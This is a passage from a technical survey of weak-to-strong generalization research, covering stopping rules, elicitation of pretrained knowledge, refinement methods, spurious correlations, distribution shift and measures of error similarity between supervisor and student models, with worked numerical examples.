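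An obvious substitute is to stop when agreement with held-out weak labels is highest. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, finds that held-out noisy labels are nearly as useful as clean ones in many typical settings. That fits the classic result for random flips, but a fixed supervisor makes the same mistakes on held-out inputs as on training inputs. In the x₁ example, the misfit falls throughout training, even while the student's true error rises from 0.010 to 0.100, so this rule would never stop. (It did capture part of the benefit in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.)

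*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) describes another rule, stopping when the training error equals the share of wrong labels. The corresponding point in the x₁ example is when the misfit equals the supervisor's error of 0.1, just after time 2. The student's error is then about 0.04, well below the supervisor's but four times the best possible. This rule also requires some correct labels, to estimate the supervisor's error rate.

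In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) choose when to stop without using any correct labels. Their method tracks how much a model's predictions on the training set change from one pass to the next, and stops where the changes are smallest. They found that this point typically comes just before the model starts to overfit wrong labels. The random feature model has no such point, because the student's predictions change more and more slowly throughout training.

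Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong large language models also significantly overfit their supervisors' wrong labels. They improve the labels and the questions together, rather than looking for a better stopping time. Removing wrongly labelled questions alone can leave a set from which the student learns little about hard questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, their method raised PGR substantially for three families of models, and to as much as 100% for some.

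A developer with even a modest random sample of correct labels can more simply save copies of the student during training and compare them on that sample. If the useful window is as wide as in the x₁ example, a few copies are enough. Copies saved at times 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would include one whose error is within 1% of the lowest possible.

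## What pretraining must already have taught the student

The students in the random feature theorems start from zero, but a language model is pretrained before it is trained on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues see this as the main reason to expect weak-to-strong generalization. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. If it does, the weak labels only have to bring out this *latent knowledge*, which the model learned in pretraining but does not yet show in its outputs. This idea is called the *elicitation hypothesis*.

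Some of their experiments support it. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, and five examples can hardly teach a new skill. In reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chats, without any data on which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, presumably because it made the relevant distinctions more prominent inside the model.

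They also measured how well a *linear probe*, a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, could read the correct answer from the student's internal activations. A probe fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then fitted a new probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct distinction easier to find in the activations. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because many of the weak labels were correct and could have taught the student part of the distinction.

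These results may also deserve less weight because the pretraining data probably contained questions much like the test questions, with answers from people who knew them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made elicitation artificially easy, and that a future model's abilities may be harder to elicit if its pretraining data contains no examples of anyone demonstrating them.

To turn the hypothesis into a theorem, one has to state what the student has before fine-tuning and what the weak labels add.

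### Choosing among concepts the student already has

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. In one example, the student should learn to talk like a pirate. They told Falcon-7B, a small language model, to answer as a pirate and asked it who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Its answer, the weak label, was in pirate talk but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A stronger model can already give the right name and talk like a pirate, so it needs the label only to identify which style to use.

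In the mathematical version, concept k maps an input x to β_k·x plus noise, and the pretrained student uses concept k with probability α_k. The ideal student would always use one target concept. The supervisor also uses the target concept, but with the wrong weights.

Suppose the student uses two concepts equally often, and the input has three features, each with variance 1. The target concept has weights (1, 0, 0) and the other has weights (0, 1, 0). The supervisor has weights (0.8, 0, 0.6), so it gives too little weight to the first feature and some weight to the third, which is irrelevant.

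| Model | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Student's average answer before training | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| Equal blend of the two | (0.65, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.275 |
| Mixture of the two concepts closest to the supervisor | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |

Somerstep and colleagues model direct training on weak labels as a fit to those labels with a pull towards the student's original average answer. The result is a blend of the first two rows. Both are biased, and no blend of them has an error below 0.27, however many weak labels there are. The paper presents this as a failure of direct training. The limit rules out a perfect student but not a gain, since the equal blend is clearly better than the supervisor.

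In the last row, the student instead uses the weak labels to pick, from all mixtures of concepts it already has, the one nearest to the supervisor. None of these mixtures uses the third feature, so that error disappears. This is the projection from the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, with the mixtures of concepts as the student class. The misfit and the gain are both 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.38. Realizability now means that the target function is one of these mixtures, which states precisely what it means for the student to have the latent knowledge.

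Nobody can list the concepts of a real language model, but anyone can sample from it. Somerstep and colleagues therefore propose *refinement*:

1. Put a number of weakly labelled examples in a prompt.
2. Add a new question, and record how the student answers it before any fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tune the student on these answers instead of the weak labels.

The student has to infer from the examples which concept they illustrate. In the numerical example, the supervisor's answers are at an average squared distance of 0.4 from the target concept and 2 from the other one. Each weak label is therefore evidence for the target concept on average, even though it is wrong. With m examples in the prompt and n refined labels, the final error is at most of order

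dσ²/n + Σ (α_k/α_target) × e^(−mρ), with ρ = c²/(36σ²),

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts, d is the number of features, σ² is the variance of the noise and c is the overlap between the supervisor's weights and the target's (0.8 in the example). If σ² is 1, the exponential factor is 0.17 with 100 examples and 0.0001 with 500. A supervisor with half the overlap needs four times as many examples.

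The proof assumes that the supervisor's weights have no overlap with any wrong concept. A supervisor with the weights (0.5, 0.8, 0) violates this assumption and is closer to a wrong concept (squared distance 0.29) than to the target concept (0.89). More examples would then make the student more certain of the wrong concept, which could be, for example, predicting what a human judge would say.

For the pirate task, Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as one of the students. GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. With Llama-2-7B as the supervisor and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the scores were:

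| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels passed on through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels mixed with the student's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Refinement was the only method that did well on both, but the style score fell to 5.70 with Falcon-7B as the supervisor. Pirate talk is also a nearly ideal case for elicitation, since these students could surely produce it before the experiment began.

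School mathematics is a harder test. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak solutions often made it much worse at solving problems, while refinement made it better. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refinement. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats both its supervisor and its own performance before this training. A student can have a high PGR without meeting the second condition.

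### Why refinement leaves some error

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, find that refinement is also limited, by how often the student infers the wrong concept from a prompt. They assume that the pretrained student and its ideal fine-tuned version have the same concepts and differ only in how often they use each one. If the student infers the wrong concept from 10% of prompts, 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong concept, and collecting more labels does not lower that share. This is compatible with the earlier bound, whose exponential term shrinks only when prompts get longer.

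Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would reach the correct function with enough data. It estimates the student's concepts from the student's own outputs, and uses the weak labels to estimate how often the supervisor uses each of its concepts. It then pairs each supervisor concept with the nearest student concept and combines the supervisor's frequencies with the student's concepts. The pairing works only if each of the supervisor's distorted concepts is closer to its own original than to any other original. For mixtures of linear functions, the guaranteed rate is so slow that halving the typical error can take about 256 times as much data. They call the procedure idealized and possibly impractical.

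They tried a rough version on the pirate task. They sorted answers from the source model into clusters, kept the cluster that most resembled the weak labels and fine-tuned the student on it. The student learned the persona and stayed accurate, whereas refinement only partly transferred the persona. They used the weak labels only to select a cluster, which makes this pure elicitation. The method requires a model that already behaves in the desired way some of the time.

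### Finding a direction inside a known subspace

Pretraining may teach the student only part of a concept. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) represents a prompt and its reply together as a vector of d numbers. The true reward is a sum over several tasks, and each task's contribution depends on a single direction θ in this d-dimensional space. The paper assumes that pretraining has given the student, for each task, a smaller s-dimensional subspace that contains θ, but has not given it θ itself for the target task. The student gets that direction from the supervisor, a small network that has nearly learned the target task's θ and has learned nothing about the other tasks.

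How hard θ is to find depends on the *information exponent* p. Roughly, p is 1 if the reward has a linear trend along θ, 2 if it has only a quadratic trend, and higher if it has neither. In the paper's simulation, d is 1,024, s is 128 and p is 4. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed to find θ is:

| Learner | Order of the number of labels | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
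| No knowledge of the subspace, correct labels | d^(p−1) | 1.1 billion |
| Supervisor that starts in the subspace, correct labels | d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) | 130 million |
| Student, weak labels | s^(3/2) | 1,400 |

The student's advantage comes from its inputs and training algorithm, not from weak labels being inherently better than correct ones. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them inside the subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The training algorithm then limits the size of each score y and replaces it with y × e^y, which creates a quadratic trend where there was none. This works only for rewards that are symmetric along θ, such as one that depends on the fourth power of x·θ but not on the third.

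The alignment with θ that the theorem guarantees for the student is never better than the supervisor's, so the theorem does not prove a gain on the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as the better model because it learns the target task while keeping what it knew about the other tasks, which the supervisor never learned.

Under weak supervision, the network units that serve other tasks provably stay close to their original directions if they start with little overlap with the target subspace, and if their tasks have more units than the target task or count for less in the reward. Standard fine-tuning preserves these directions less well in the same network, even with correct labels for the target task. If another task's direction resembles the target's, many of that task's units turn towards the target direction before the target task's own units have aligned with it. In the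 simulation, where the two directions had a correlation of 0.3, the other task's units kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction through 10,000 steps of weak supervision. Under standard fine-tuning, their alignment with the target direction reached about 0.8.

This does not guarantee that weak supervision preserves a model's abilities, because the theorem covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the second layer to the supervisor's labels in the usual way would drive the other tasks' weights to zero, since the labels carry no information about those tasks. The comparison also changes the inputs and labels together, and they expect that other forms of standard fine-tuning could avoid the forgetting.

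### Pretraining as a warm start

Without pretraining, a student may not learn at all. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a *single-index model* in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The correct answer in this model is f(v*·x), where f is a known curve and v* is one unknown direction. They represent hard concepts by assuming that f has an information exponent of at least 3, as f(z) = z³ − 3z does.

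A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.01 with v*. When the information exponent is 3, the pull towards v* is proportional to the square of the alignment, so it starts at about 0.0001 of its full strength and random noise overwhelms it. If the number of labels is only proportional to the number of dimensions, the student makes no progress in the limit of many dimensions, even with correct labels. The strong ceiling is then below the supervisor's performance, so there is no gap to recover.

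Yao and colleagues model pretraining as *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction v along which unlabelled inputs vary the most. If v is close enough to v*, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth. The method cannot tell v from −v, so the weak labels decide between them before fine-tuning begins. The student's squared distance from v* after fine-tuning is then at most about

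w × (squared radius of the region) + (1 − w) × (a term for the step size + 2φ²/μ²),

where w falls from 1 towards 0 as training goes on, μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the truth, and φ limits how far the weak labels can distort that pull. The region that the proof guarantees is tiny, between 0.6° and 6.1° around v* for the three curves they tried, although simulations suggest that it can extend to about 50°.

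The bound describes how a warm start helps, but it guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region. If the supervisor is also inside, the inequality behind the theorem implies that the supervisor's squared distance from v* is at most φ²/μ². That is at most half of what the bound allows the student after long training, so the student could end up worse than its supervisor.

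One of the simulations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Students that started with an alignment of 0.7 or 0.9 with the truth did better than their supervisor, whose alignment was 0.5, but they were already ahead of it before they saw a weak label. A student that started at about 0.4 is better evidence, because it began behind the supervisor and overtook it when the step size was right.

Yao and colleagues then tested real language models. Their students were 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points, or *checkpoints*, during pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The tasks were to predict which of two replies people or an AI judge had preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. At the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, the students failed to beat their supervisors. The students'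 accuracy then rose quickly, passed the supervisor's and levelled off, a pattern Yao and colleagues call a phase transition.

The experiment shows that a large model needs enough pretraining before it can improve on a smaller one. It provides less evidence about elicitation, because an early checkpoint would probably also do badly with correct labels. Charikar and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale when they cut their student's pretraining and the student became the weaker model.

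To find out what changes during pretraining, Yao and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes on the checkpoints. The table shows how well the probe's accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss each predict the students' accuracy, measured by R².

| Student and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
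| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. This is useful but not very surprising, because the students in this experiment were also linear classifiers on a frozen model. The probe's accuracy is therefore nearly the same as the student's strong ceiling.

### A student that learns the feature from weak labels

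*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a student that learns a new feature with no pretraining. Each input consists of three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class. A hard signal is either a certain pattern or its exact negative, so its effects cancel out for the linear supervisor. On inputs with only hard signals, the supervisor can do no better than chance. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights. Some units happen to start out more aligned with the pattern and others with its negative, so the network can learn both.

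As in Shin and colleagues' account, the student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. How well it learns the hard signal depends on the number of weak labels.

When data are scarce, the student memorizes the noise in each input and ends up fitting every weak label, including the wrong ones. This can still be harmless. The student's error becomes very small if

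n × b² × h⁴/(σ⁴d)

is above a certain constant, where n is the number of weak labels, b is the share of inputs with both signals, h is the strength of the hard signal, σ is the strength of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. If inputs with both signals are half as common, the student needs four times as many labels. Below a similar threshold, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so even here the theorem leaves room for a gain.

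When data are abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes any noise. If training stops early, it answers even the wrongly labelled training inputs correctly. With further training, the correctly labelled inputs contribute little because the student already fits them. The wrong labels on hard-only inputs then dominate the updates, and the student may start to unlearn the hard signal. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a proof, but its simulations are consistent with it. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate. The student ended up close to that with 75 weak labels and did better with 2,000. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse.

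A test on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Each image contained two digits, either both odd or both even, and the student had to tell which. The digits 4 to 9 were so faint that they served as hard signals. On average, the student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. These averages cover just five runs, and the student's accuracy varied between runs by about as much as these differences.

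This is compatible with the result that a student without pretraining cannot learn, because the two papers study tasks of different difficulty. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the hard signal is a fixed pattern that recurs in many inputs, and a randomly initialized unit can respond to it from the start. In the single-index model, the early gradient signal is far too weak for the number of labels available. With an information exponent of 3 and d-dimensional inputs, training from a random start takes on the order of d² correct labels, or 100 million when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues accept that theorems like those of Medvedev and colleagues prove gains without pretraining, but they claim that large language models need pretraining in practice.

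A gain therefore does not prove that the student had the concept beforehand. The student may have learned it from the supervisor's labels, if enough of them were correct.

### Testing whether the concept is there

Someone who wants to rely on elicitation can check whether the student already has the concept before any weak training. The simplest test is to put a few examples in the prompt and ask questions whose answers are known. A student that answers well has the concept, because a handful of examples cannot have taught it. Poor answers are weaker evidence that the student lacks the concept, since in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, prompting worked badly for smaller students that still improved with fine-tuning.

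A linear probe can find a concept that prompting misses. But it needs correct labels, and with thousands of activations as input, it may learn something from almost any network. To show that pretraining taught the concept, the probe should therefore do clearly better on the finished model than on a very early checkpoint. If the concept usually occurs with some other feature, the test questions should also include cases where only one of the two is present. For example, if all the safe code used to train a probe for "this code is safe" is also tidy, the probe may have learned to detect tidiness. Testing it on tidy but unsafe code would reveal the mistake.

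To separate elicitation from teaching, a developer could remove the inputs that might have taught the concept. In the patch example, these are the inputs with both an easy and a hard signal. If a student trained without them still gets hard-only inputs right, it must have learned the hard signal in pretraining. On real data the sorting would be imperfect, so a drop in accuracy would be easier to interpret than no drop. The developer could also repeat the weak training on earlier checkpoints. If the gain is just as large at a checkpoint where the concept can't be detected with the probe, the weak labels probably taught it.

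Somerstep and colleagues insist that the student's performance also be compared with its performance before weak training. If good prompting alone does equally well, the weak labels have elicited nothing new.

All these tests use questions that someone can answer, and pretraining data tend to contain answers to such questions. A fairer test would use an ability the student has never seen demonstrated. The AlexNet image experiment comes close, because its student had seen no class labels in pretraining. But people can recognize the objects in those photographs, so correct labels were available to check the result.

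## Checking for systematic supervisor errors and changed data

A student that already has the right concept may still learn a different one if the supervisor's mistakes follow a rule. Suppose 100 photographs show 50 cows and 50 camels. In 90 of them, cows appear on grass and camels on sand, and in the other 10 the backgrounds are swapped. The student can classify the photographs by the animal's shape, which is always right, or by the background, which is right 90 times. Supervisors A and B each mislabel 8 photographs. A relies mostly on the background, so all 8 of its mistakes are on swapped photographs, while B's mistakes are random.

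| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that match the shape | 92 | 92 |
| Weak labels that match the background | 98 | about 84 |
| Rule that fits the weak labels better | background | shape |
| Student's mistakes | 10 | 0 |
| Gain, in photographs | −2 | +8 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one student gets worse than its supervisor and the other becomes perfect.

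### Chance errors and systematic errors

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, estimate how much information labels with chance errors like B's carry. If a random process flips 20% of yes/no labels, each label carries about 28% of the information in a correct one. More data can make up for this loss, but not for systematic errors like A's.

Xu, James and Ryu compared systematic and random label errors on medical images. Their labeller, BiomedCLIP, is a pretrained model larger than any of the students, so the experiment is evidence about kinds of error, not about weak-to-strong gains. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with students trained on equally many random errors, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on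 skin lesions. But they scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP often confused one disease with another but its labels still helped to separate normal from abnormal images. Systematic errors can therefore be better or worse than random ones, depending on whether the rule behind them agrees with the truth on what matters for the task.

A larger student did not help on the tissue slides. Six students with 8 to 89 million parameters scored within 0.024 AUC of one another when weak labels dominated training.

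### When the groups are unequal

A background that usually appears with one kind of animal is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in most of the data but has nothing to do with the correct answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the minority of examples that break the pattern, such as cows on sand, makes up different shares of the supervisor's and the student's training data.

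Their model is a linear regression in which *core* features determine the correct answer and *group* features reflect whether an input belongs to the majority or the minority. Both models can represent the truth, and as in the work of Dong and colleagues, the supervisor's errors come from noise in its training labels. Some of them affect its weights on combinations of core and group features, of which the student has fewer. Let m_sup, m_weak and m_test be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, the weakly labelled data and the test data. If weak labels are plentiful and the two models' group features do not overlap, then

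supervisor's error = K × (p + (m_test − m_sup)² × G),

student's error = K × (1 + (m_weak − m_sup)² × G).

K depends on the label noise and the number of correct labels, p is the number of the supervisor's group features plus one, and G measures how far apart the two groups are.

With p = 3, G = 50, and a minority share of 0.4 in the supervisor's data and 0.5 in the test data, the supervisor's error is 3.5K. The student's error is K if the minority share in its own data is also 0.4, 3K if the share is 0.2, and 5.5K if it is 0.1. Even unlimited weak labels would not remove this added error, because the student averages the supervisor's errors over its own data, and they average out best when that data has the same mix as the supervisor's training data.

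The formulas cannot be exact for two distinct groups. Error on a mixed test set is the weighted average of the errors on each group, so it should change linearly with m_test, but the supervisor's formula contains a squared term. The formulas are therefore unreliable for predicting exactly where the gain disappears, and the experiments are better evidence for the general effect.

Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer of five pretrained vision models, using four image datasets. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the original training set. When the supervisor's data were balanced, students did better as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor's data had the original imbalance, students trained on equally imbalanced data beat their supervisors on all four datasets, but the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced.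 Balancing only the student's data can therefore make the student worse.

Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training as a remedy:

1. Train the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep only the inputs on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain it on their weak labels with the loss (1 − r^q)/q, where r is the probability the student gives the weak label and q is between 0 and 1.

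This loss is at most 1/q, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded, so a few wrong labels to which the student assigns very low probability cannot dominate training. Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and group shares. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the datasets, and was 21% for the worst-performing group on Waterbirds. When the supervisor's data were imbalanced and the student's were not, part of the benefit came from removing a disproportionate number of minority inputs in the second step, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix. The minority still did better in these tests, but developers worried about rare failures should check that this holds in their own case.

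### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examines a more drastic change in the data, where the supervisor learns from one source and labels data from another. They trained AlexNet, the supervisor, on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19.

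They also used data with natural changes: animal photographs from cameras in new places (iWildCam), tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from other years (FMoW). The table shows percent accuracy, with ordinary photographs for comparison.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, learned weights | Strong ceiling |
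|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

On the unchanged photographs, the student trained by one supervisor recovered about 61% of the gap to its ceiling. On the changed data it recovered very little, although the ceilings show that the student's features were good enough for at least the first two tasks.

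The column with learned weights shows the results of their method, RAVEN. Supervisors trained on the same data can differ a lot in how well they perform on unfamiliar data, so RAVEN is designed to favor the better ones. It first trains the student only on inputs that all the supervisors label the same way. It then trains on all the inputs, alternately adjusting the student and each supervisor's weight so that the student's predictions match the weighted blend of labels as closely as possible. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN sets the weights without using correct labels.

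RAVEN still closes less than half of the gap. It also relies on the supervisors making different mistakes, because a mistake they all share looks like agreement and enters the first stage of training. The supervisors here differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues concede that this may not capture how human annotators differ.

Some changes in the data do little damage. When supervisors trained to judge helpfulness labelled harmlessness data, the student recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the supervisors were trained on harmlessness. The student of the helpfulness-trained supervisors had three times as many examples, though, which probably hid some of the damage.

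### When the student meets new data

The data can also change after training. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied this for reward models, using both Llama and Qwen models. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small supervisor on half of the examples with correct labels, had it label the other half, and trained a student with eight billion parameters on the supervisor's labels. They then tested both models, without further training, on the other two datasets about the same theme.

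The table shows percent accuracy for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test dataset | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling from HelpSteer3 | Strong ceiling from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |

A developer who tested the student only on HelpSteer3 would not suspect that it is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels are only a small part of the reason, since even a model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels is just 61.0% accurate there. Averaged over all tests on a dataset other than the training one, ordinary students were 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. With correct labels from the original dataset, the gap would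 still be 5.2 points, so the weak labels account for only 1.2 points.

The ordinary students still beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, although the paper's title suggests that the gains disappear. However, the gain on one dataset did not predict the gain on another. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.1 points on that dataset but nothing on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. One trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

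Some of the lost accuracy may reflect different standards for what counts as the better reply, rather than error. The datasets differ in their prompts, their reply styles and who judged the replies. Human annotators judged those in HelpSteer3, for example, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. A reward model can learn one dataset's standard perfectly and still score badly on the other dataset.

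Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single dataset pushes the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset, so they add a penalty for moving the student's activations away from those of the pretrained model. The penalty raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, and reduced the average accuracy drop from using weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. But with the same penalty, the corresponding Qwen student scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

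### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

Average accuracy also doesn't show how confident a student is when it is wrong. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, count the student's mistakes on pairs of replies where the student scores the better reply below 25% and the supervisor scores it between 25% and 75%. On these pairs the supervisor is too unsure to correct a confident student. They call the share of such cases among all the student's mistakes "blind-spot deception", but it measures only confident error, not any intention to deceive.

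The experiments used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences. The supervisor learned from correct labels, either by imitating the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on a reward model's scores of its own replies. The student then learned from the supervisor's labels by either method, which gave four combinations.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Share of mistakes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Share of mistakes, HH-RLHF |
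|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Students trained by reinforcement learning made more of these mistakes in every comparison. The supervisor that made the problem worse varied by dataset, so the student's training does not fully explain the mistakes.

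Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues compared, the variance of the student's confidence tracked these mistakes best, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They suggest using it as an early warning. But the correlation comes from only eight data points, and part of it is built in, because a student whose scores all stay near 50% cannot be confidently wrong. A student that is confident and right may also have high variance, so high variance is a reason to look more closely, but finding the mistakes requires correct labels.

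Their theoretical bound is less useful here because it can never guarantee a gain. It limits the student's squared error to at most (√supervisor's error + √misfit)², which is never below the supervisor's own error. For example, with a supervisor's error of 0.04 and a misfit of 0.01, the limit is 0.09.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so simple agreement exaggerates how similar they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

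CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If they are never wrong on the same question, they agree on only 60% and CAPA is −0.25. CAPA requires correct labels only for computing chance agreement, which depends on the models' accuracy.

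Goel and colleagues measured CAPA between supervisor and student before any weak training, for 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Students improved more when the two models were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and improvement. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since the correlation was only −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models. That is still statistically significant but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

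They also compared the trained students' answers with those of the supervisor and the strong ceiling. The students correctly answered 72% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, which must come from the students' own knowledge. The students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. They probably learned something from the supervisor on these, so the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. The students' average accuracy was 86.3%, while at least one of the supervisor and the ceiling was right on 89.2% of questions.

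Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. They compared models of similar ability, not weak supervisors with strong students. If the pattern extends to such pairs, future students will share more of their supervisors' mistakes and so correct fewer of them.

### Carrying out the checks

A developer can start each check without correct labels, but needs labels from a trusted source to finish it.

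| Check | Without trusted labels | With trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Split the results by group | How often student and supervisor disagree in each group, and how confident they are | Each model's error in each group |
| Test on changed data | Whether an answer changes when only an irrelevant detail does | Each model's error on the new data, and the strong ceiling there |
| Compare the two models' errors | How often they agree | CAPA, and the number of corrected, new and shared mistakes |

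For yes/no questions, the gain depends only on the inputs where student and supervisor disagree, so a developer can save labels by checking those first. If the two models disagree on 150 of 2,000 inputs in a group, 150 trusted labels are enough to calculate the gain on all 2,000. In the example of cows and camels, two labels would show that both of the student's disagreements with supervisor A are new mistakes, but would not reveal the 8 mistakes the student copied. Finding those requires trusted labels on inputs where the models agree, especially the swapped photographs.

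If a group makes up 0.5% of the inputs, a random sample of 400 contains two of its members on average and none about 13% of the time. Li and Cai prove that such gaps do unavoidable harm when someone uses the sample to choose among supervisors, and that the harm can be large even if the supervisors' average errors look acceptable. It is better to draw a separate sample from each group that matters.

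When nobody knows which groups matter, the developer can collect trusted labels on a general sample, mark where the supervisor was wrong, and train a simple classifier on the student's features to predict those mistakes. If the classifier does better than chance on fresh inputs, the mistakes follow a rule that the student can represent. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that no such rule exists, because the sample may have been too small or the rule too complicated for the classifier.

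When a student does badly on data that differ from its training data, the developer can look for the cause by comparing it with the strong ceiling, which is a student trained on correct labels for the original data. If the strong ceiling does just as badly on the new data, better labels for the original data will not help, and the developer needs training data that resemble the new inputs. If it does much better, the weak labels caused the bad result.

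Trusted labels from other tasks can sometimes serve as a substitute. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used them to train a classifier that predicts whether the student can already answer a question correctly. Where it probably can, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.3% on science questions, but only from 65.9% to 68.6% on reading questions, where the ceiling was near 90%. The classifier has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on, so it needs the same test on changed data as the student.

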